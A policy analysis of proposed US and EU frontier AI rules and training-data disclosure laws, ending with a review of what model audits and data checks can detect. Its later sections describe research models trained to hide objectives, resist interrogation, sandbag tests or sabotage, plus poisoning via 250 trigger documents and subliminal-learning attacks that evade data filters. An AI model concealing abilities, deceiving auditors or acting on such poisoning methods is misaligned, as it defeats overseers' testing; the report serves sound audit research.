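Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the broader Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Both rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, that the Commerce Department would license. Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one for continuous assessment. Other large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse welcomes these tiers but fears a shortage of licensed auditors. The bill would require a congressional watchdog to examine the auditing market every year.

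Private auditors could work faster than an agency and make technical judgements more independent of the White House. But the companies pay them, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. A larger gap, according to Sexton, is that neither draft requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should go ahead. The Commerce Secretary could suspend development, deployment or internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is therefore closer to continuous auditing with emergency powers than to licensing.

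Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, would model a new AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokers fund and that oversees them under a government regulator. By Taylor's account, frontier developers would fund the AI body and volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Sacks makes nearly the opposite complaint, that self-regulation is a "fig leaf" for a government agency that would approve models. Both could be right about different versions of the body. It would depend on the companies if they funded it and submitted models voluntarily, but it would become a licensing authority if the government made its approval compulsory.

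In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only for unacceptable risks in these areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Quartz reported that Anthropic's accompanying framework would tie fines to a company's global revenue.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) extended this in November to work inside companies. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and before staff use it, and accept embedded evaluators. After a large jump in capability, they would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authority in charge could extend the wait, or stop training or deployment if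 a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities.

These proposals deal with early danger better than a review at release, but they also give officials more power over a company's research. Sacks sees regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic could afford compliance better than a new competitor, though the rules would also restrict Anthropic. Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded by renewing his call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

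**Embedded assessors.** Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. GovAI describes two early trials. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

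Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors also work on site, but they have legal powers. AI companies admit their assessors voluntarily and can withhold information from them. Zvi argues that access has already fallen short of what was promised because companies want to protect their intellectual property. GovAI recommends taking serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if other controls fail, to the government. On-site assessors can learn things that an outside tester would miss, but someone else would need the authority to act on their findings.

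### Prospects in Congress

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Any that it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

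Other Democrats want the government to do the testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer supports compulsory government review because he thinks private audits alone are not enough. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that 60 Senate votes for an AI bill are probably possible but an override would be hard. His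 examples of measures that might win such large majorities include whistleblower protection, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms, but not compulsory review.

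## What data-level accountability means

The Risk Evaluation Act would let American officials demand a developer's training data. Existing laws in the European Union and California mainly require developers to publish a description of that data. Officials could search the data itself for weapons instructions or a copied book, which they couldn't do with a description.

Public debate often calls data-level accountability "transparency", but it involves four separate activities:

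- Documentation is the developer's own record of its data, including its provenance, the history of where the data came from and how the developer changed it.
- Disclosure is the publication of some or all of that record.
- In an audit, an outsider inspects the data.
- In verification, someone tests a claim about the data against evidence that does not rest on the developer's word.

### What each would reveal about one dataset

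Suppose a developer collects ten million posts from 300 web forums about medicine and trains a model on them. The developer's internal documentation lists the forums, the collection dates and the filter that removed 400,000 posts, and includes an engineer's note that one forum's terms forbid copying. If the model later gives odd medical advice, staff can trace the problem to a source, but nobody outside the company has any of this information.

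The developer then publishes a summary that describes the data as "publicly available health forums", gives the years of collection and states that personal information may be present. Readers know roughly what kind of text the model learned from, but a patient who once posted on a forum cannot tell whether those posts are in the dataset.

An auditor searches the posts and finds patients' full names and 900 questions from a medical licensing exam. The exam questions are an example of contamination, which is test material in training data that inflates test scores. The auditor also finds 250 nearly identical posts recommending a dangerous dose of a common drug, all from accounts created in the same week. This looks like data poisoning, in which someone places material in training data to change how a model behaves.

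The auditor has still seen only the copy the developer supplied. To verify the list of forums, someone could compare it with website owners' logs of visits by the developer's crawler. If the logs show visits to 340 forums, 40 more than the list names, the developer would have to explain the difference. It may have collected posts from those 40 forums and never used them, so whoever checks the list would also need evidence from the training run, and methods for producing such evidence are still being developed.

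Outside audits of real training data are rare. In one case, researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train one of the first widely used image generators. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows this only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. Courts can also order an inspection. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an American ruling that let data owners examine developers' training data for unauthorised use of their work.

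### Different interests need different facts

Someone checking a dataset for safety needs to find the actual dangerous or planted passages, because a general description of the data can be accurate without revealing them. For example, "publicly available health forums" would accurately describe the invented dataset with or without the 250 posts about the drug.

Shen and colleagues work out the least disclosure needed to serve several other interests. A description is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a developer licensed its data. Other questions require access to the data, which can range from a yes-or-no answer about one document to a full copy of the dataset.

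| Interest | Typical question | Least disclosure that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Did the developer use my book? | A yes-or-no answer about that book |
| Privacy | Are my name and likeness in the data? | A yes-or-no answer about that person |
| Bias | Does the data represent the people the model will affect? | A large random sample, or all of the data |
| Honest test scores | Did the model train on the test questions? | A yes-or-no answer about each question |

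No current policy that Shen and colleagues examined requires developers to answer such yes-or-no queries. The answers would also need careful interpretation, because a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases, and a passage from a book may have reached the dataset through many websites that quoted it.

Data checks also protect some interests better than others. A representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model, and a developer can correct for an unrepresentative one by giving some examples more weight in training. Testing the finished model may therefore be a more direct way to check for bias than inspecting its data. But testing a model cannot show whether patients consented to the use of their posts or whether the developer paid for a book.

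Even limited information about a model's training data could help testers judge how much of its score comes from memorization. Hugging Face's *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel*, a statement to a US government advisory committee, proposes that developers at least list their datasets, with the size and purpose of each, and say where they got the material and on what terms.

### The European summary of training content

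Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including many well below the frontier, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty also applies to openly published models, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the Act's guidance that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets.

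The Commission published the template in July 2025. It is a six-page form in three parts, as described in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026):

- General information covers the provider, the model and the broad types of training data, such as text or images.
- The list of sources has separate entries for public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from websites, data from users, synthetic data and anything else.
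- The part on processing covers what the developer did to remove illegal content and to respect copyright owners who had opted out of automated copying.

The form requires the most detail about crawled material. Developers must identify their crawlers and list the websites they took the most data from, a requirement that the law firm Pinsent Masons highlighted when the form came out. Another firm, Slaughter and May, says developers can disclose less about licensed data.

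Developers report how much data they used by choosing from a few broad bands. Kieran Maynard, who compiles the published summaries, found that Google reported "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta reported the same for Muse Spark. One company could have used several times as much text as the other, and readers couldn't tell.

A developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its provider describes only the data it added. The Polish model Bielik, for example, was fine-tuned from a model by the French company Mistral, so readers need Mistral's summary to learn about the original training.

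### Who has complied with the European rule

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission could not enforce it in the first year. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published short passages about their data, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged these to be far less detailed than required.

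Compliance improved as enforcement approached. By about July, Maynard had found summaries that used the template for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported many more. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a list of models whose required summaries it could not find. The list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and more than six Google models.

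In their published summaries, none of the providers the lab assessed in August named the specific websites they had crawled, although the template calls for them. Mistral also did not name its crawlers, so website owners cannot use its summary to find those crawlers in their logs.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that these companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal enquiries (*L'UE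 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate questions about their additional safety duties.

If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Breaking the rules themselves can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In serious cases the AI Office could also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies. Arab 48 notes that a request for information does not establish that a company has broken the law. So far, the Commission's known enforcement of the summary duty has aimed to get developers to publish summaries and explain themselves,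 and the Commission has not announced that it has checked any published summary against the data.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. It covers systems available to Californians, including free ones, released or substantially updated since the start of 2022. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) sets out the twelve required topics:

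1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, for which ranges and estimates are acceptable
4. the types of data
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
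9. any cleaning or other processing, and the reasons for it
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used synthetic data

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and national security systems available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

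Unlike the EU, California has no standard disclosure form. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it under the state's general unfair competition law. Shen and colleagues put the civil penalty under that law at up to $2,500 per violation. A private person could sue only after losing money because of a missing disclosure, and could not collect the civil penalty.

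Companies have taken "high-level" to allow broad descriptions. OpenAI's filing covers its systems as a group and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives about 2018 as the start of collection. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator can learn almost nothing from these filings about whether either company used a particular drawing.

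### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. It also argues that forcing a company to publish its trade secrets takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than other speech. He accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in general terms without showing how its own data differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without going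 to court, which made xAI's position harder to defend.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

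The law remains in force during the appeal, which concerns only whether to block enforcement for now, so either result would leave the constitutional questions open. If xAI eventually wins on the First Amendment, other American laws that make developers publish facts about their data would be at risk too. A duty to show data to officials in confidence would raise a different question, because the company would not have to tell the public anything.

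### Does disclosure work?

Blankvoort and colleagues tested how well the first European summaries followed the template. They wrote 242 questions, such as whether a contact address was present, and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to important questions. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score covers how easily a reader can find and understand the information.

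| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document resembled the template but did not mention the legal duty, so Microsoft may not have meant it as the official summary. In one answer about data sources, Microsoft stated that it follows the laws on personal information.

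*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can fill in the form, rich companies can too. The argument is convincing about the effort involved but less so about companies' willingness, because an open project has fewer commercial secrets and may face less risk of a lawsuit.

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much the public learned. Bria scored highly partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. The researchers also had no access to the companies' training data, so a well-written false summary could have earned an A.

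Shen and colleagues identify three points at which disclosure laws fail. The first, the specification gap, is the difference between what a law is for and what it makes developers disclose. For example, AB 2013 makes a developer state whether its data includes copyrighted work. For a large model, the answer will nearly always be yes, because so much of the internet is under copyright. That answer doesn't tell a novelist whether the data includes a particular novel, which is what the novelist needs to know.

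The enforcement gap is that no one can both make developers disclose and check that their disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues compare summaries of AI training data with American nutrition labels, which campaigners for data transparency often hold up as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both it and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling. False data summaries should be harder to catch than false food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in cereal without the manufacturer's help but cannot work out from a finished model how many documents its developer used.

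Finally, there is an impact gap if nobody changes their behaviour. Customers cannot avoid models trained on copyrighted work if every good model was trained on it. Developers can also comply in ways that tell people little. When the United States made food companies declare sesame, an allergen, more of them began listing it as an ingredient, because overstating was safer than leaving it out. A developer can likewise protect itself by writing that its data "may include" personal information, whether or not it has checked.

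These criticisms apply more strongly to California than to the EU, which has a standard form, a responsible office and much larger fines. The EU still has the specification gap, because even a complete list of the main websites would not show an author which pages the developer kept.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detail about a dataset's contents is unlikely to be enough for accountability, which also requires knowing why developers made their choices. For instance, companies do not explain how their crawlers prioritise pages, and research suggests that these choices can favour older, much-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Documentation written afterwards tends to make a messy series of decisions look tidy, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

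In the invented dataset, the filter that removed 400,000 posts might have dropped most of the posts in non-standard English. Someone inspecting only the final dataset would not see the missing posts or learn why the developer chose that filter. This is a good reason to require developers to record decisions as they make them. But Orr's argument applies less to copyright and privacy, where people can often act once they know their work or personal details are in the data.

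### The developers' objections

**Trade secrets.** xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is a serious objection to publishing a full list of sources and proportions, since the choice and mixture of data help make one model better than another. It is weak when applied to the summaries companies have actually published, because a competitor learns little from the phrase "public internet data". However, a summary vague enough to protect the developer usually doesn't help anyone else either.

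Developers could give details of their training data to a government in confidence. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register frontier models before deployment and report the amount, type and provenance of their training data. Registration would not be a licence, but developers would have to confirm or update each entry twice a year, and governments would fine those that did not comply.

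**Legal exposure.** A developer that admits to using copyrighted books or personal records gives potential claimants evidence. Shen and colleagues think it may be rational to break a disclosure law with small penalties when honesty could lead to much larger liability under copyright or privacy law. In the EU, the purpose of the summary is to help people enforce their rights, which partly answers this objection. A developer is not entitled to secrecy merely because someone might have a valid claim against it. But a law with weak penalties does leave candid developers worse off than silent ones, and larger penalties for silence or false statements would reduce that disadvantage.

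A precise list of data sources could show an attacker where to plant material, and a detailed description of the filters could help the attacker get past them. Developers also have good reason not to publish passages about weapons or copies of people's medical posts. But keeping sources secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can guess that developers crawl large public websites, and a site's owner can see any crawler that identifies itself. The security argument against disclosure is strongest for the filters and the raw data, and the European template and AB 2013 don't require developers to publish either in full.

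Confidential reporting would answer much of the trade-secret objection and most of the security objection. It would help a government looking for dangerous material, but authors and patients would learn nothing unless the government also answered their questions. The agency would need experts and secure storage, and CAISI's budget is already small for the testing it does. A confidential report is still the developer's own account, so officials would have to verify it.

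## What model tests miss and what data checks miss

Even with a complete and truthful record of a model's training data, officials would not know what the model can do. Tests of the finished model also leave gaps, some of which only the data can fill. Researchers measure these gaps by building models with known defects and asking people or AI agents to find the defects.

### The search for a hidden objective

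In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenged four teams to identify it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A language model can learn to exploit these biases instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including one in favour of film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so.

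*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, failed. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data. But this was a single team that lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure alone does not show how much difference the data made.

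Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can repeat it many times because each starts without knowing the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to success. The 42% may be too high, because the researchers also used this challenge to develop the agents.

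In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and questioning was even less productive. They trained the model to resist interrogation, and an automated questioner almost never got it to reveal its objective, even when the questioner already knew the objective. Two techniques that had produced clues in 1.2% and 11.4% of the original model's responses produced almost none with Llama. One feature of the model's internal activity did appear when the model exploited a bias, but the researchers were unsure whether this would have led a team to the objective.

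### Access to the model or to its data

AuditBench tests how well an auditor can identify a model's hidden behaviour without any training data. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse, raising success only from 40.2% to 46.9% even on the group of models where they helped most. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also found only marginal gains from seeing a model's internal activity, though its experiments did not cover access to weights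 or training data.

Good questioning can therefore partly make up for limited access to a model. But some of the best questions in AuditBench worked by getting the model to reproduce traces of its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally, which ordinary conversation rarely revealed. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditing agent followed up this clue. The agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor with the training data could have read such conversations directly.

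The results also depended on how the researchers trained each model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A tester who doesn't know how a developer trained a model can't tell which of the two rates is the better guide.

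*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) compares access to the data with access to the model more directly. Some AI companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this to remove the safeguards. The researchers had an AI auditor examine eight harmful models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and rate the danger. They calculated how many audits of harmful models would raise an alarm if the company tolerated false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of harmless ones.

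| What the auditor could use | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to the model | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and its own questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to what it found in the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

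Questions alone caught almost nothing because several of the models misbehaved only when a request contained a particular phrase or was in code. The auditor could find the phrase or the code in the data and then use it to test the model. Asking ordinary questions in addition to checking the data was no better than checking the data alone, whereas adding tests adapted to the data roughly doubled detection.

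The exact figures are uncertain because the auditor carried out only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means a single false alarm. Across all possible alarm settings, the auditor did slightly better with the data alone than with the full set of tools. It would rate a harmful model above a harmless one about 85% of the time with only the data, compared with 81% with every tool. The full set helped most when the company could tolerate very few false alarms.

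A customer's dataset is also tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that can go into pretraining, so an auditor could not inspect a frontier model's training data as thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive access to training data.

### Models that conceal their abilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities can miss them if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which AISI and partner organisations had one team create sandbagging models and another try to detect them. The detecting team received five models and did not know how the other team had trained them. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three others.

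With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team then classified two correctly, still fewer than guessing would achieve on average. Training was more useful for measuring ability than for detecting deception. One correct example of how to answer a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Letting testers fine-tune models is still worthwhile, because a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to recover the ability more than it needs to establish whether the model concealed it.

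The exercise had only one detecting team and was deliberately hard, because the other team could train models specifically to defeat it, as a malicious developer might. Accidental sandbagging could be easier to find. Even without such training, models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

Audits of outputs can work well when a model does not hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit methods on five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. A human auditor, using about 2,100 test conversations from an automated system, classified all five correctly within two hours without needing the training data.

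Working alone, the automated system identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. So a review can miss a defect that its own tests have exposed, particularly if the testers have only a few days to read the results.

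### How little data can change a model

AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, studied how much planted material it takes to change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They planted documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not.

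Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. The largest model in this study was trained on 260 billion tokens. At 0.1%, a share used in earlier work, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The number of documents mattered much more than their share, so diluting them in a larger dataset offers little protection.

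A test of the finished model would probably miss this change. Even ten thousand clean results don't show how the model responds to a trigger phrase that none of the tests contained. An inspector could find the planted documents in the dataset, but a small random sample would be unlikely to include any.

The study does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model dangerous. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and it is easier to make a model produce gibberish than to make it give useful help with an attack. In a separate experiment with another trigger, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. But planted examples in fine-tuning also made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

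### What a score means without the data

Contamination with test questions can make a test score impossible to interpret. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and gets a share *a* of the remaining questions right through ability. If its memory is perfect, its score is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*,

and its real ability is

*a* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

If a model scores 80% on a test and has memorised none of the answers, its ability on new questions is 80%. If it has memorised half of the answers, its ability is 60%, and if it has memorised 80% of them, its ability could be zero. A tester can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. They also need to know *c*, the share of answers the model has memorised, which depends on the training data.

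The same calculation applies to the test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of known software vulnerabilities. If the model had memorised half of them, its success rate on the others would be about 79%. If it had memorised three-quarters, the rate would be about 58%. Both rates would be high, but they would imply different levels of danger to software with unpublished flaws.

Contamination in a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead a government to be too cautious. Contamination is more dangerous in a test of safeguards, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in a test, but the developer had trained it to refuse 90% of those exact requests. By the same formula, it would refuse only 90% of new ones, so its real failure rate would be 10%, ten times the rate in the test.

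Testers can avoid much of this problem without seeing the training data by writing new questions and keeping them secret. AISI does this with its private cyber ranges, where a model that breaks into a network it has never encountered has shown a real ability. New tests take a long time to build. Old public tests take less work and allow comparisons between models, but testers need information about the training data to interpret the scores.

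### Harmless-looking data that passes on traits

A basic limitation of data checks is that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on their design, the learning algorithm and the training settings, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. In some recent experiments, the data also changed a model in ways that a careful reader of that data would not have foreseen.

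In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
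2. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The choice of numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the effect to the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. When researchers excluded those positions from training, most of the effect disappeared. A person reading the sequences would not know which positions mattered.

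Researchers disagree about how far this happens outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained student models with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was moderate in size, and vanished when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the standing instruction given to the model before each conversation. In one experiment, an untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the student model mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the same instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% with no instruction. A test that doesn't use the training instruction could therefore miss a trait that the data check had already missed.

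However, although subliminal learning is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same original model, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it can cross between different models if the teacher answers a broad range of questions. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used the effect to develop a form of data poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including one in which another model reworded every example. They recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

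The fragility matters when judging ordinary training, where nobody is trying to pass on a trait, but the poisoning result matters more for security because an attacker can choose the conditions that work. Both findings are relevant to developers who train models on text from other models, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they do.

Reading such data reveals little, but if the developer has recorded which model wrote each synthetic dataset, auditors can examine that model for unwanted traits. They can also examine the student, the model trained on the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, which extends the research beyond text, used changes in a student's weights to identify traits it had acquired, without using the training data.

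### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful responses on subjects other than programming. A data inspector might find the flawed code but would have no obvious reason to expect the model to misbehave on other subjects.

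Egler and colleagues included a second dataset from Betley's work among their harmless examples. It also contained insecure code, but for educational purposes, and training on it did not cause broad misbehaviour. A filter that searched only for insecure code would not distinguish it from the first dataset.

The same data may also affect two starting models differently. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour was uneven across test questions, and that the model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow training predicted some of the variation. Testing the trained model is the more direct check, provided that the tests cover more than the subject of the training.

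### Abilities that come from no document

Reinforcement learning creates another gap, because a model learns from its own attempts. A training task might consist of a faulty program and an automatic check of whether the model has exploited the fault. An inspector could read both and find no explanation of how to exploit it. To see what the model learned, the inspector would also need records of the model's attempts.

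A developer that wants to limit a model's ability may have to remove reinforcement-learning tasks as well as text. The Chinese company Moonshot found hacking material in both when it examined the training for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The tasks included research into software vulnerabilities, and a check of the documents alone would have missed them. Moonshot removed both kinds of material, so the result does not show how much of the model's hacking ability came from each.

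### Why filtering needs both checks

Developers filter training data partly because abilities are hard to remove later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reviews attempts to make models forget and concludes that it is extremely hard to remove an ability from a base model. But filtering out whole documents can discard useful material, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

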